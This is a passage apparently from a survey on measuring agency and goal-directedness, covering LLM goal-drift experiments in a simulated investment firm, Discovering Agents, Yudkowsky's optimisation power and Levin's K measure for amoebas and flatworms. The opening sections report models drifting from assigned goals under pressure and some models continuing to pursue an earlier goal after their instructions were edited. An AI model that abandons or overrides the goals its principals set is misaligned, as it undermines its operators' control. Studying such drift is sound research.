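A model may also start with the right goal and later lose it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this in a simulated investment firm. They told a model to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and arranged the stocks so that it could not do both. Over 30 rounds, news reports and emails from unhappy colleagues put pressure on the model to pursue the other goal, but it never received a direct instruction to change. The drift score was the share of the budget that went to stocks that served its assigned goal without this pressure, minus the share under pressure. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the score would be 0.2.

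Each test used 20 random seeds. With a prompt that only stated the goal, the four models drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 from the profit goal and by 0.25 to 0.37 from the emissions goal. A prompt that told them to ignore everything else reduced the drift significantly. The same models could follow the goal when the prompt was more insistent, so a lack of ability does not fully explain the drift.

Newer models resist this pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the test with a strong prompt and found almost no drift over 30 rounds in models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. In a second test, the older GPT-4o-mini played the first 30 rounds and drifted, then a newer model took over with access to the full record. Several newer models continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

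It is hard to say what the others lacked. Some stated the right goal but didn't fully act on it. In a related test, models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told the models to use the whole budget. But GPT-5-mini also fell short when the prompt didn't explain that the budget included stocks the models already held, and it followed the goal perfectly when the prompt did. Some apparent drift can therefore be a misunderstanding of the instructions.

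In another experiment, the same model played throughout. After it had spent 15 rounds maximising profits, the researchers edited its original instructions, changing the goal to minimising emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profits, although Claude usually switched when it could reason before acting. In the first 15 rounds, a model that was following its instructions could have bought the same stocks as one that would go on repeating its earlier choices.

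## Finding agents by intervention and by looking inside

A habit and a choice can produce exactly the same record, as they could for the stock-trading models before the researchers edited their instructions. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use the example of a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse heads left or right over ice, which makes it slip the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and otherwise in the left-hand one, and the mouse has to move before it knows which. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

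0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it heads left, the chance is 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese and has learned these odds should head right every time. A mouse with a fixed habit of heading right would do the same, but moving the goal distinguishes the two, as with the speck and its lamp. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time, only the mouse that wants cheese will eventually switch.

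Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because its size would stay the same if the pipe were wider. They argue that Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices could wrongly classify such a rock as an agent, since it uses only what a system actually does. That comparison also has trouble with behaviour as simple as "head right", because mentioning a goal can't shorten the description.

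### Values and mechanisms

The method uses object-level variables, which take a new value in each trial, and mechanism variables, each of which determines how one object-level variable depends on the others. In the example, the object-level variables are the mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy, the mechanism for the position is the chance of slipping, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is the chance that the cheese is on the right.

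The difference matters because the mouse can adapt only to changes that last. Pushing the mouse into the left-hand square in a single trial changes an object-level variable, and the mouse cannot learn from it beforehand. The mouse can adjust if the experimenter puts sand on the ice in every trial, which changes a mechanism. To measure the mouse's policy, the experimenter waits until it has stopped learning and then watches many more trials.

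### Tracing the algorithms

The discovery algorithm takes each pair of variables, holds all the others fixed, changes one of the pair and checks whether the other responds. If it does, the algorithm draws an arrow between them. The six variables in the example give 30 such checks, since each pair has two directions. Most of the results are obvious, such as that the mouse's choice affects its position. The important checks involve its policy:

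1. Change the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, and leave the cheese mostly on the right. Heading left now succeeds 70% of the time, so the mouse learns to head left. The algorithm draws an arrow from the chance of slipping to the policy.
2. Restore the ice and put the cheese mostly on the left. The mouse again learns to head left, so the algorithm draws an arrow from the cheese's location to the policy.
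3. Force the mouse to head left in every trial. Neither the ice nor the placing of the cheese changes, so there are no arrows in the opposite direction.
4. Give the mouse cheese with a fixed probability wherever it ends up, and change the ice again. The mouse now has no reason to adapt. Its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese.
5. Put the mouse in a random square whatever it chooses, and change the cheese's location again. The mouse has no reason to adapt here either, so its response in step 2 depended on what its choice could achieve.

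The algorithm labels the arrow from the cheese's location to the policy "terminal", because the mouse appears to value the cheese for its own sake. The agency-identification algorithm then classifies a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and as a utility if one leads out. The mouse's choice is a decision, getting the cheese is a utility, and the mouse's position is neither. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. A mouse with a fixed habit doesn't respond in steps 1 and 2, so the algorithm finds no agent.

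Step 5 helps with the speck in its channel of water, where a device wired to move toward light also follows a moving lamp. Suppose the observer clamps the speck in place and records only which way it tries to step. The device will still try to step toward each new position of the lamp, which shows that its response does not depend on reaching the lamp.

Kenton and colleagues also apply the method to actor-critic systems, a common design for learning programs. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action that the critic rates highest. The method identifies both parts as agents, with accurate prediction as the critic's utility and the critic's rating as the actor's. A researcher who treated only the critic as an agent might wrongly conclude that the system does not try to influence its reward. When the system is described with fewer variables,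 the method identifies the whole system as one agent that does try to influence its reward.

Another example is a system that recommends content to get clicks. One proposal for stopping it from manipulating people's opinions is to reward it for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real ones. Kenton and colleagues show that this may fail if the model is built from data about past users. If recommendations influenced people differently, the model would change, and the system would adapt its policy in response.

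### What the theorems guarantee

Kenton and colleagues prove that the discovery algorithm draws the correct arrows if the experimenter can make every necessary intervention and knows the exact probabilities of the results, which would strictly require infinitely many trials. Their main theorem guarantees that the two algorithms together identify the right decisions, utilities and agents. It relies on five assumptions:

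- Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each.
- Every agent chooses the best available policy after every change.
- Agents always break ties in the same way, so they never switch policies without a reason.
- Terminal arrows lead only into the mechanisms of decisions.
- The experimenter can make each variable depend on the others by any fixed rule.

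The theorem therefore applies to systems made up of ideal agents and passive parts. A real mouse adapts slowly and imperfectly. The method can still find the mouse's decision if the changes matter enough to the mouse and it can learn about them. But unless all the assumptions hold, the method may also label something a decision when it isn't one. A lack of response is also ambiguous, because the mouse may not have noticed the change.

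The first assumption excludes some common situations. If a person and a robot assistant share exactly the same goal, the algorithm treats them as one agent. It would presumably do the same with an ant colony whose members all work toward one outcome, so it couldn't show whether each ant is an agent. The algorithm can also miss an agent whose choice affects its own utility only by changing what another agent decides.

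Most learning programs stop learning when their training ends, so a trained game-player will keep the same policy even if someone reverses its controls. By this definition, the training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally is not. Kenton and colleagues accept this awkward result because they think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. Language models may be an exception, because a tester can use the prompt to tell the model about the change, as one would tell a person, and see whether it acts differently.

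### Labels and degrees

Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on *Discovering Agents* and later criticised it in a paper with colleagues on maximum entropy goal-directedness. They object that a researcher has to label the mechanisms by hand, and that the theory doesn't determine which variables should get the label. In their example, a mouse in a corridor can see the cheese. The algorithm finds an agent if the researcher labels the cheese's location a mechanism, but not if the researcher treats it as an ordinary variable, although the causal relationships are the same in both cases.

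Kenton and colleagues can reply that a mechanism is whatever stays fixed from one trial to the next. This clarifies the distinction, but the researcher still decides what counts as a trial. If the cheese moves once a week, its location is a mechanism if each run counts as a trial, but an ordinary variable if a trial lasts a month.

Another objection is that the method can answer only yes or no. A mouse that adapts after ten trials and one that barely adapts after ten thousand would both count as agents. Maximum entropy goal-directedness gives a score instead, but measuring it in one situation can't distinguish a habit from the pursuit of a goal. When the cheese is mostly on the right, a mouse that always heads right gets the maximum score of 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring the score across interventions, but leave this to later work. If the cheese were mostly on the right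 in half the trials and mostly on the left in the other half, the mouse with the habit would score 0, like the mouse in the corridor that always turned left.

They also point out that the discovery method is theoretical. Kenton and colleagues reasoned about what the system in each example would do, and did not run the algorithms on a real system.

### Removing the triggers

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) proposes a much simpler intervention for AI systems. The tester removes all user messages, scheduled tasks and outside events, then checks whether the system still does anything that comes from its internal state. If it doesn't, it can score at most 3 out of 5 for idle behaviour. Presgraves scored six systems, and only Airi, a companion program, passed. Airi averaged 3.86 when idle, compared with 0.86 for ChatGPT and 0.57 for the coding agent Claude Code.

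This is weak evidence, because Presgraves built Airi and was the only rater. He had used Airi for about eleven months but scored the other five systems from documentation. Airi also runs on a regular timer, which Presgraves doesn't count as a trigger because it only gives the program time to compute. A rater who did count it would cap the affected scores at 2.

Starting an activity unprompted is also different from pursuing a goal. A weather simulation would keep producing new weather after the tester removed every trigger, while a chess program that plays to win does nothing until its opponent moves.

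### Three classes of information processing

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, also argue that behaviour alone can't establish agency. They look for something that must be true of the way any agent processes information, and divide systems into three classes:

Class I (memoryless): R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t)

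Class II (stateful): R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)

Class III (self-modifying): R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t, where T_(t+1) = G(T_t, R_t)

Here I is the input, R is the response and ε is random noise. In Class I, the system multiplies its input by a gain, α, which may change over time but never because of the input. In Class II, T is a fixed operation that can involve a memory of earlier inputs. In Class III, the operation changes after each response, according to the rule G. Kagan and colleagues put simple reflexes in Class I and networks of living neurons in Class III. They suggest blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they are not aware of seeing, as a possible example of Class II. They propose that only Class III systems can be agents.

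They simulated one circuit from each class. The first is a switch that alternates between two gains on a timer. The second is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltages. The third is an adaptive memristor, which also uses slow averages of its own activity to adjust the strength and baseline of its input.

One test is to drive each circuit with a regular wave and plot its output against its input. If a circuit has no memory, the same input always gives the same output at a given gain, so the points lie on a straight line. In the memristors, the output also depends on what came before, so the plot forms a loop. If the circuit adapts, the loop shifts over time.

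Another test uses a wave whose frequency rises from 0.1 to 10 Hz. Kagan and colleagues take a window of about four seconds, move it forward by about a second at a time, and fit a straight line in each window:

y(t) ≈ m(t) u(t) + b(t)

For input u and output y, the slope m is the circuit's current gain and b is its baseline. If m or b keeps changing, the circuit may be adapting. A final test switches the input abruptly between positive and negative and measures how long the output takes to follow.

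| Circuit | Output against input | Gain as the frequency rises | Delay after each switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed switch | Two fixed lines | Constant | None |
| Memristor | Loop that repeats | Settles at a constant value | Small and constant |
| Adaptive memristor | Loop that shifts | Falls at first, then rises clearly | Grows steadily |

The tests separate these three circuits, but the rising-frequency test could mislead someone who used it on other circuits. Kagan and colleagues put low-pass filters, which block fast signals, in Class II. For a simple filter with a cut-off frequency of 1 Hz, the fitted gain at frequency *f* (in Hz) would be 1 / (1 + *f*²). It would fall from 0.99 at 0.1 Hz to 0.01 at 10 Hz even though the filter had not changed. To detect adaptation, the tester would need to return to an earlier frequency and check whether the gain had changed. The shifting loop is better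 evidence because its input stays the same throughout.

More fundamentally, the line between Classes II and III depends on how one describes the system. The ordinary memristor has an internal quantity that changes according to a fixed rule, and Kagan and colleagues count this quantity as memory. The adaptive memristor's extra adjustments also follow fixed rules. If we count those adjustments as memory too, the whole circuit has a fixed rule and belongs in Class II. The same is true of any Class III system in which G is fixed. The researcher must therefore decide what is memory and what is part of the rule, much as a user of *Discovering Agents* must decide which variables are mechanisms.

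Even if the line were clear, being in Class III would not be enough for agency, as Kagan and colleagues acknowledge. The adaptive memristor reaches that class by keeping its average activity and variability near preset targets. The test could therefore only rule candidates out. Ruling them out requires consistent classification, but Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II.

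The proposal gives recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next, as an example of Class III, but it includes no tests of artificial networks. During training, the network's weights change in response to its output, which fits Class III. After training, the weights are usually fixed and only the internal state changes, which seems to fit Class II. It is also unclear which class a language model with fixed weights belongs to, so the proposal doesn't settle whether current AI systems meet the condition.

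### Reading internal states as beliefs

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) gives a condition for interpreting a system's internal states as representing beliefs about the world. An observer may assign a belief to each state if, whenever an input moves the system to a new state, the new state's belief is the one Bayes' rule gives.

One of their examples is a machine that watches coin tosses and stores only *k*, the number of heads minus the number of tails. Suppose the coin is one of two kinds: the first lands heads two-thirds of the time, and the second one-third. We can read *k* as the belief that the odds are 2^*k* to 1 in favour of the first kind. Each head adds 1 to *k* and doubles the odds, as Bayes' rule requires, because the first kind is twice as likely to land heads. On this reading, when *k* is 3, the machine gives the first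 kind a probability of 8/9. A faulty counter that went back to 0 after the third head would not fit this reading, because its odds would drop to even instead of rising to 8 to 1.

The working counter has other consistent readings. If the two kinds of coin land heads 90% and 10% of the time, the odds become 9^*k* to 1, and a *k* of 3 represents a belief of 99.9%. Nothing inside the machine determines which reading is right. Every machine also has a trivial reading, in which the world has only one possible state, so the machine's belief never changes.

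Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add goals and actions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the state of the world directly. It has to infer that state from observations and choose actions that bring the most reward over time. Biehl and Virgo call a machine an agent, relative to a particular problem of this kind, if its states can be read as correctly updated beliefs and it always takes the best action for its current belief:

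ω(*m*) = π\*(ψ(*m*))

Here *m* is the machine's internal state, ψ(*m*) is the belief assigned to it, π\* is the optimal policy and ω(*m*) is the machine's actual output. To show that such machines exist, Biehl and Virgo built one from a problem Edward Sondik solved in 1978. This machine stores a single number between 0 and 1, which represents the probability that the world is in the first of two hidden states, and changes its action when that number crosses 0.1188.

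Different pairs of beliefs and goals can often explain the same system. Suppose a mouse has a counter like the coin machine's, which goes up when the mouse smells something on the right and down when it smells something on the left. The mouse heads right whenever the count is positive. We can say that it wants cheese and believes the cheese is probably on the right, or that it wants to avoid cheese and believes the cheese is probably on the left. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes the same ambiguity for an observer who sees only behaviour. It combines each possible goal with an environment that the system might believe it is in, and identifies the combinations for which the system's policy is optimal.

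An experiment can help if the mouse is able to learn. A mouse that wanted to avoid cheese but kept running into it would eventually head the other way. If the mouse follows a fixed counter, it will never change direction, and both readings will remain possible.

Biehl and Virgo's definition requires a system's beliefs to be consistent but not true, so a system that is wrong about the world can still be an agent. How the system came to exist doesn't matter either, so a trained policy that has stopped learning can qualify, although Kenton and colleagues would generally exclude it unless its training counted as part of the system. However, Biehl and Virgo's definition also requires that the observer know exactly how the system works inside, and that the system follow Bayes' rule perfectly and always act optimally. Biehl and Virgo don't consider these conditions realistic for living organisms.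 A rough internal map, like the one Arghal and colleagues decoded from a language model, would not meet them.

Under a looser definition of belief, almost anything can be said to have beliefs. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, treat a belief as a set of possibilities without probabilities. They prove that if a system can keep some quantity within limits chosen by an observer, the observer can interpret the system's states as beliefs about its environment. Their definition of keeping a quantity within limits is broad enough to include a brick in a room that stays between 19 and 25 degrees by itself. We can then say the brick believes the room is in this range, but this belief never changes and the brick never acts on it.

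## Measuring efficiency against blind search

The brick in the last example does nothing to keep its room at a steady temperature. One way to exclude such cases is to ask how often chance would produce the same outcome, or how long it would take. Unlike the baseline in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), chance doesn't depend on human performance, so it can also be used for tasks people can't do, such as regrowing a head.

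### Optimisation power

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring how small a target a system hits. The observer ranks all the possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them, then counts those at least as good as the one it achieved:

optimisation power = log₂ (all possible outcomes / outcomes at least as good)

Suppose someone wants ten books in alphabetical order and prefers arrangements with fewer pairs of books out of order. Only one of the 3,628,800 possible arrangements is perfect, so achieving it takes 21.8 bits of optimisation. If two neighbouring books end up the wrong way round, ten arrangements are at least as good (the perfect one and the nine with one pair out of order), and the optimisation power falls to 18.5 bits.

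An outcome worth many bits is unlikely if nothing was aiming at it, so Yudkowsky treats it as strong evidence of an optimiser. A reader of his essay objected that applying Bayes' rule also requires the probability of that outcome if there was an optimiser. If every plausible optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though an outcome at least as good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

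The observer also has to know what the system prefers. Any sequence of 30 coin flips would count as 30 bits if a mind had wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky answers that a goal must shorten the description of what happens, and this goal doesn't. His requirement is similar to the penalty on complicated utility functions. He thinks a goal is most useful when we can predict where a system will end up but not how it will get there. For example, we may not know which book the person will move first but still know how the shelf will look at the end.

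### Easy search spaces

A small target can be easy to hit. In the comments on a follow-up essay, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a reader called Toby compared two tasks that each require an output of 10 million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ. Only two outputs qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the output must be a music file that sounds nice. Far more outputs qualify, so success scores fewer bits, even though composing a song is much harder than the first task, which a few lines of code can solve.

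Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because we see the short program at once, and that it is the harder task for a searcher that tries outputs at random and learns only whether each one passes. He is right, but few searchers get so little information. If the tester also reported how many neighbouring bits matched, a program could fix the bits one by one and finish in about 10 million steps. The number of bits therefore measures the size of the target, while the difficulty of reaching it depends on the clues available during the search. Yudkowsky accepts that some spaces are easier to search than others, but he thinks a space has an absolute level of difficulty only for random selection.

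Optimisation power also ignores the resources a search uses. Natural selection has produced extraordinary organisms, but Yudkowsky did not want a measure that rated it as intelligent as human engineers, who would have done far better with billions of years of experiments. He therefore defined intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, and suggested dividing the bits of optimisation by the resources used, though he admitted that this was crude. By that measure, a mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion operations is as efficient as one that gets 80 bits from two trillion.

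Random guessing needs about 2^*b* tries to reach an outcome worth *b* bits. If each try took one operation, guessing would reach 40 bits in about 1.1 trillion operations, so the first of the two minds is hardly better than blind search. Guessing would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations to reach 80 bits, or about 600 billion times as many as the second mind used.

### The K measure

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, use this kind of ratio to measure intelligence in living things. Michael Levin is a biologist and a leading advocate of basal cognition, the disputed view that cells and tissues have simple forms of cognition. The measure is

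K = log₁₀ (cost of blind search / cost of the system's own search)

A K of 0 means the system does no better than chance, and each extra point means it is ten times more efficient. What each search uses can be measured in time, energy or any other unit, provided the unit is the same for both. If a task has independent stages whose efficiency ratios multiply, their K values add.

To calculate K, a researcher first has to define a problem space with five parts. Chis-Ciure and Levin adapted this scheme from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work on human problem-solving, and they suggest how it might apply to an amoeba and a flatworm:

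| Part | Meaning | Amoeba | Flatworm |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Possible configurations, including the start and the goal | About 500 patches of cell surface | Distribution of cells and voltages in the body |
| Operators | Possible moves, each with a cost | Pushing out part of the cell, about every 15 seconds | Cell division, migration and specialisation |
| Constraints | Moves that are physically impossible | Bulges that would tear the membrane | Rules about which end becomes a head |
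| Evaluation | How good each state is for the system | Energy used | Difference from the normal body shape |
| Horizon | How many steps ahead the system looks | About 1 | About 22,000 |

The blind searcher must choose its moves at random, but search the same space under the same constraints, with each move using the same resources. Otherwise a researcher could give any system a high K by making the search harder for the blind searcher.

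Suppose the speck starts at the left wall of its water channel, ten steps from the lamp, and always steps right when it is at the wall. If it otherwise steps left or right at random, it needs 100 steps on average to reach the lamp. If it instead steps towards the lamp 90% of the time, it needs about 12.2, so its K is log₁₀ (100 / 12.2) ≈ 0.91. In a channel 100 steps long, the averages are 10,000 and about 125, and K rises to 1.90. Chis-Ciure and Levin describe K as automatically normalised for the difficulty of the task, but here it more than doubles while the speck's policy stays the same.

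### An amoeba and a random walk

The first calculation concerns *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a soil amoeba that crawls toward a chemical signal called cyclic AMP. The cell has to travel 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length. A random walker covers a distance L in a time of roughly L²/D, where D measures how fast it spreads out. Chis-Ciure and Levin use a D of 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute:

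100² / 40 = 250 minutes = 15,000 seconds

100² / 30 ≈ 333 minutes = 20,000 seconds

The midpoint for the random walk is 17,500 seconds. Chis-Ciure and Levin give the real amoeba's time as about 100 seconds, so the amoeba is 150 to 200 times faster than the random walk, and K is between 2.18 and 2.30. Another common formula, L²/2D, halves the random walk's time and gives a K of 1.88 to 2.00. They take this small change as evidence that the result is robust.

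The figure of 100 seconds is a bigger problem. It implies a speed of 60 micrometres per minute, but *The physics of eukaryotic chemotaxis* (Levine and Rappel, 2013), one of the sources Chis-Ciure and Levin cite for it, gives about 10. *The C-Terminal SynMuv/DdDUF926 Domain Regulates the Function of the N-Terminal Domain* reports 10.23 micrometres per minute for normal cells moving toward cyclic AMP. At 10 micrometres per minute, the journey takes 600 seconds and K falls to between 1.40 and 1.52, or between 1.10 and 1.22 with the other formula. These values assume a straight path, but Levine and Rappel report that typically at most about 70% of the distance a cell crawls is in the direction of the signal, which would lower K by another 0.15.

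The value of D is also uncertain. In *Hypoxia triggers collective aerotactic migration in Dictyostelium discoideum*, Cochet-Escartin, Demircigil and colleagues (2021) measured D at 40.2 square micrometres per minute with very little oxygen, but 19.2 at normal levels. The lower value makes blind search slower and raises K to about 1.7 for a 600-second journey.

The shape of the space matters more than either correction. Both formulas describe movement along a line, but an amoeba has to find a particular place on a surface. Suppose the target is 20 micrometres wide and at the centre of a dish 2 millimetres across. The standard diffusion equations imply that a random walker starting 100 micrometres from the centre would take about 115 times as long as L²/D, which adds about 2 to K. A larger dish would raise K further, even if the amoeba followed the same signal along the same path.

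This calculation uses little of the problem space in the table. It tracks the position of the whole cell rather than the patches on its surface, measures the time taken rather than the energy used, and omits the horizon.

### A flatworm and its genes

The second calculation uses an experiment from *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria* (Emmons-Bell, Durant et al., 2019). The researchers put *Dugesia japonica* flatworms in barium chloride, which blocks the channels that carry potassium in and out of cells. About 83% of the worms lost their heads within three days. By day 37, they had grown complete new heads that could tolerate barium. The worms lost this tolerance after 30 days in fresh water, so it did not come from a permanent genetic change.

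About 2,700 of the worm's 138,026 known coding sequences were more or less active in the new heads than in normal ones. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm had to change the activity of one particular set of ten of these genes. They then calculate how long a blind search for that set would take:

1. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten genes from 2,700.
2. The worm has about 100,000 stem cells. If each tries one new set every time it divides, trying them all takes 5.6 × 10²² rounds.
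3. A round lasts about 30 hours, so the search takes about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe.
4. The worm took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds.

K is therefore log₁₀((6 × 10²⁷) / (3.2 × 10⁶)) ≈ 21. Chis-Ciure and Levin call this a minimum, because they ignored most of the worm's genes and everything that happens to a protein after a cell makes it.

However, nobody has shown that the worm needs ten changes, or that only one set of ten would work. If *m* sets would work, blind search would find one *m* times sooner and K would fall by log₁₀ *m*. In 37 days, the 100,000 stem cells could try about 3 million sets. If one set in 3 million worked, blind search would be as fast as the worm and K would be 0. The table shows how much K depends on these assumptions, with the worm's time fixed at 37 days.

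| Assumption | Time for blind search | K |
|---|---|---|
| One set of 10 genes among 2,700 | 6 × 10²⁷ seconds | 21.3 |
| A billion such sets would work | 6 × 10¹⁸ seconds | 12.3 |
| One set of 5 genes among 2,700 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ seconds | 8.6 |
| One set of 3 genes among 2,700 | 3.5 × 10⁹ seconds | 3.0 |
| One set of 2 genes among 2,700 | 3.9 × 10⁶ seconds | 0.1 |
| One set of 10 genes among 132 | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ seconds | 8.0 |

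The last row uses a newer count from *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor* (Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin, 2026), which compared 12 barium-adapted worms with six untreated ones and found only 132 genes whose activity differed. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the earlier experiment pooled tissue from the heads of several worms, while the new one analysed whole worms individually and used a different threshold for a change. Still, K falls by 13 points when researchers change how they count genes, so it can't be a minimum.

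The calculation also assumes that nine correct changes out of ten are no better than none, as in Toby's task when the tester only says yes or no. Suppose instead that each correct change helps a cell a little and that the worm can detect which cells are doing better. It could then try changing all 2,700 genes at once, each in a different cell, keep the best change, and do this ten times. Ten rounds of 30 hours take 12.5 days, so this simple procedure would be faster than the real worm. We don't know whether single changes help, but that affects the search time much more than the number of possible combinations does.

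### Evolved responses

A worm that inherited its response to barium may not have searched. People who pull a hand away from a hot stove don't try random combinations of muscles first, yet the same kind of calculation would give them an enormous K. The search, if there was one, took place over many generations of their ancestors.

Chis-Ciure and Levin argue that flatworms do not typically encounter barium in nature, so they can't have evolved a specific response to it. But they could still have evolved a general one, since many ordinary disturbances upset the balance of ions in a cell, and a worm that can correct such an imbalance might cope with barium too.

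In the newer experiment, ten of the 12 adapted worms had similar patterns of gene activity and the other two had a different one, though two worms are too few to establish a second type of response. Kapsetaki and colleagues conclude that the worms did not each find their own solution from a large number of possibilities. They also suggest that the response may be built in, because worms that lived alone responded much like those in groups. The worms were clones, so an inherited response should look much the same in all of them. But their responses would also look alike if the worms had searched and only one or two solutions existed. Researchers would need to follow gene activity in one worm over time to distinguish these explanations, but the current method destroys the worm.

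If the response is inherited, it is unclear whose effort should count. The same problem arose with the small program that passed IQ tests, whose programmers had done most of the work. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the chess computer Deep Blue, which its programmers built once but which had to work out every game for itself. If we added the roughly 3.85 billion years of evolution to the worm's 37 days, its K would fall from 21 to about 11. Counting every organism that lived in that time as a separate trial would reduce it much further.

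### A ball rolling downhill

A ball rolling down a slope also beats a random walk. If we divide a one-metre slope into centimetre steps, the ball takes 100 steps to reach the bottom. A walker that starts at the top and steps up or down at random takes 10,000 on average, so the ball's K is 2. Chis-Ciure and Levin gave the amoeba about the same score, but hardly anyone would say that the ball is looking for the bottom.

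Chis-Ciure and Levin could reply that the random walker must obey the same constraints as the ball. Gravity prevents the ball from rolling uphill, so the walker shouldn't be able to go uphill either. The walker would then reach the bottom as quickly as the ball, and K would be 0.

This reply gives the right answer for the ball, but the same reasoning applies to the amoeba. Receptors on the amoeba's surface bind more cyclic AMP on the side nearer the source, and a chain of chemical reactions then pushes that side forward. If we count those reactions as constraints, the blind searcher also has to crawl toward the source, and the amoeba's K is 0 too. To get a positive K for the amoeba, we must treat the reactions as its policy but gravity as a constraint on the ball. This means we have to decide that the amoeba is an agent and the ball is not before we calculate K.

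K cannot distinguish a speck that is seeking a lamp from one that is drifting toward it until the lamp moves. The observer also chooses the goal, so any system that reliably ends up in one place will have a high K if the observer picks that place as the target.

K becomes more informative if the researcher changes the task. If the researcher puts a ridge across the slope that the ball can't roll over, the ball stops behind it for good, while a random walker that can climb eventually gets past. An amoeba copes better than the ball when conditions change. Levine and Rappel describe how cells reorganise their front and back when an experimenter moves the source of the signal. Chis-Ciure and Levin's definition of intelligence requires a system to reach its goal despite unforeseen obstacles. A single value of K can't show whether a system does this, but a series of values for different obstacles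 could. Training experiments on cells similarly look for changes in behaviour after new experiences.

### Assumptions in the open

Chis-Ciure and Levin agree that K is only as good as its null model. In their example of a small brain circuit with 10,000 neurons and a million connections, a blind search could vary the connection strengths, the firing rates or the exact timing of every spike, and each choice would produce a different K. They argue that the measure's main virtue is that it forces researchers to state such choices and show how much they matter. They answer the objection that organisms obviously do better than chance by saying that once researchers put a number on the advantage, others can test it and refute it if it is wrong.

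This is a reasonable defence. Chis-Ciure and Levin published their inputs, so anyone can check the amoeba's speed or change the number of genes, which isn't possible with a general claim that cells are intelligent. But publishing the inputs doesn't justify putting an amoeba and a flatworm on one scale. The amoeba's K of 2 comes from a walk along a line and the flatworm's 21 from a guess about how many genes matter, so the difference of 19 is almost no evidence of which is more intelligent.

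A comparison within one problem space is safer, because the cost of blind search is the same for both systems and cancels out:

K₁ − K₂ = log₁₀ (cost for system 2 / cost for system 1)

But then we are only comparing two costs, and the faster system may not be the more intelligent one. In the experiment that measured normal amoebas at 10.23 micrometres per minute, cells that made an extra fragment of a protein called NKAP crawled at 18.54, with no significant difference in how directly they moved. If both kinds of cell have the same blind baseline, the faster cells' K is 0.26 higher. If the blind searcher has to crawl at each cell's own speed, as the rule about shared constraints seems to require, the faster cells' K is 0.26 lower, because the time for a random walk falls with the square of the speed, provided the time between turns stays the same.

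## Behavioural experiments on cells, tissues and simple programs

Levin's K measure compares a system with blind search. Levin had earlier proposed a more practical test, in which a researcher tries several ways of changing a system's behaviour to find out which works best. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022) uses the result to place systems on an "axis of persuadability".

### The axis of persuadability

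At one end of the axis are systems that change only if someone alters their mechanism. At the other are systems that a good argument can change. Levin describes four points along the way:

| Tool | Example | What the experimenter needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rewiring | Mechanical clock | Detailed knowledge of the mechanism |
| Changing a set point | Thermostat | A way to read and change the stored target |
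| Signals, rewards and punishments | Dog | Something the animal responds to |
| Reasoned argument | Person | Reasons the person can understand |

A set point is the value to which a system returns. Someone can lower a thermostat's set point from 20 degrees to 18 without knowing how the heating works, but rewarding the thermostat would have no effect. An owner can train a dog with rewards without knowing any neuroscience, because the dog's brain makes the necessary changes itself.

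Levin judges a tool by how much prediction and control it provides for the effort and knowledge it requires. If a simpler tool works just as well, that counts against ascribing more agency. Attributing hopes and dreams to a thermostat, for example, doesn't help anyone predict or control it. Ascribing too little agency is also a mistake, since nobody could teach a dog to sit by adjusting its neurons one at a time. A system's material and origin don't determine how much agency to ascribe to it. This approach is close to Dennett's intentional stance, but it considers control as well as prediction.

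A tool such as argument can also work on a system that doesn't understand it. A voice-operated door and a helpful person may both respond to "open the door, my hands are full". Levin requires a system at the far end of the axis to understand the argument, so a tester would have to give the same reason in different words, then a bad reason in similar words.

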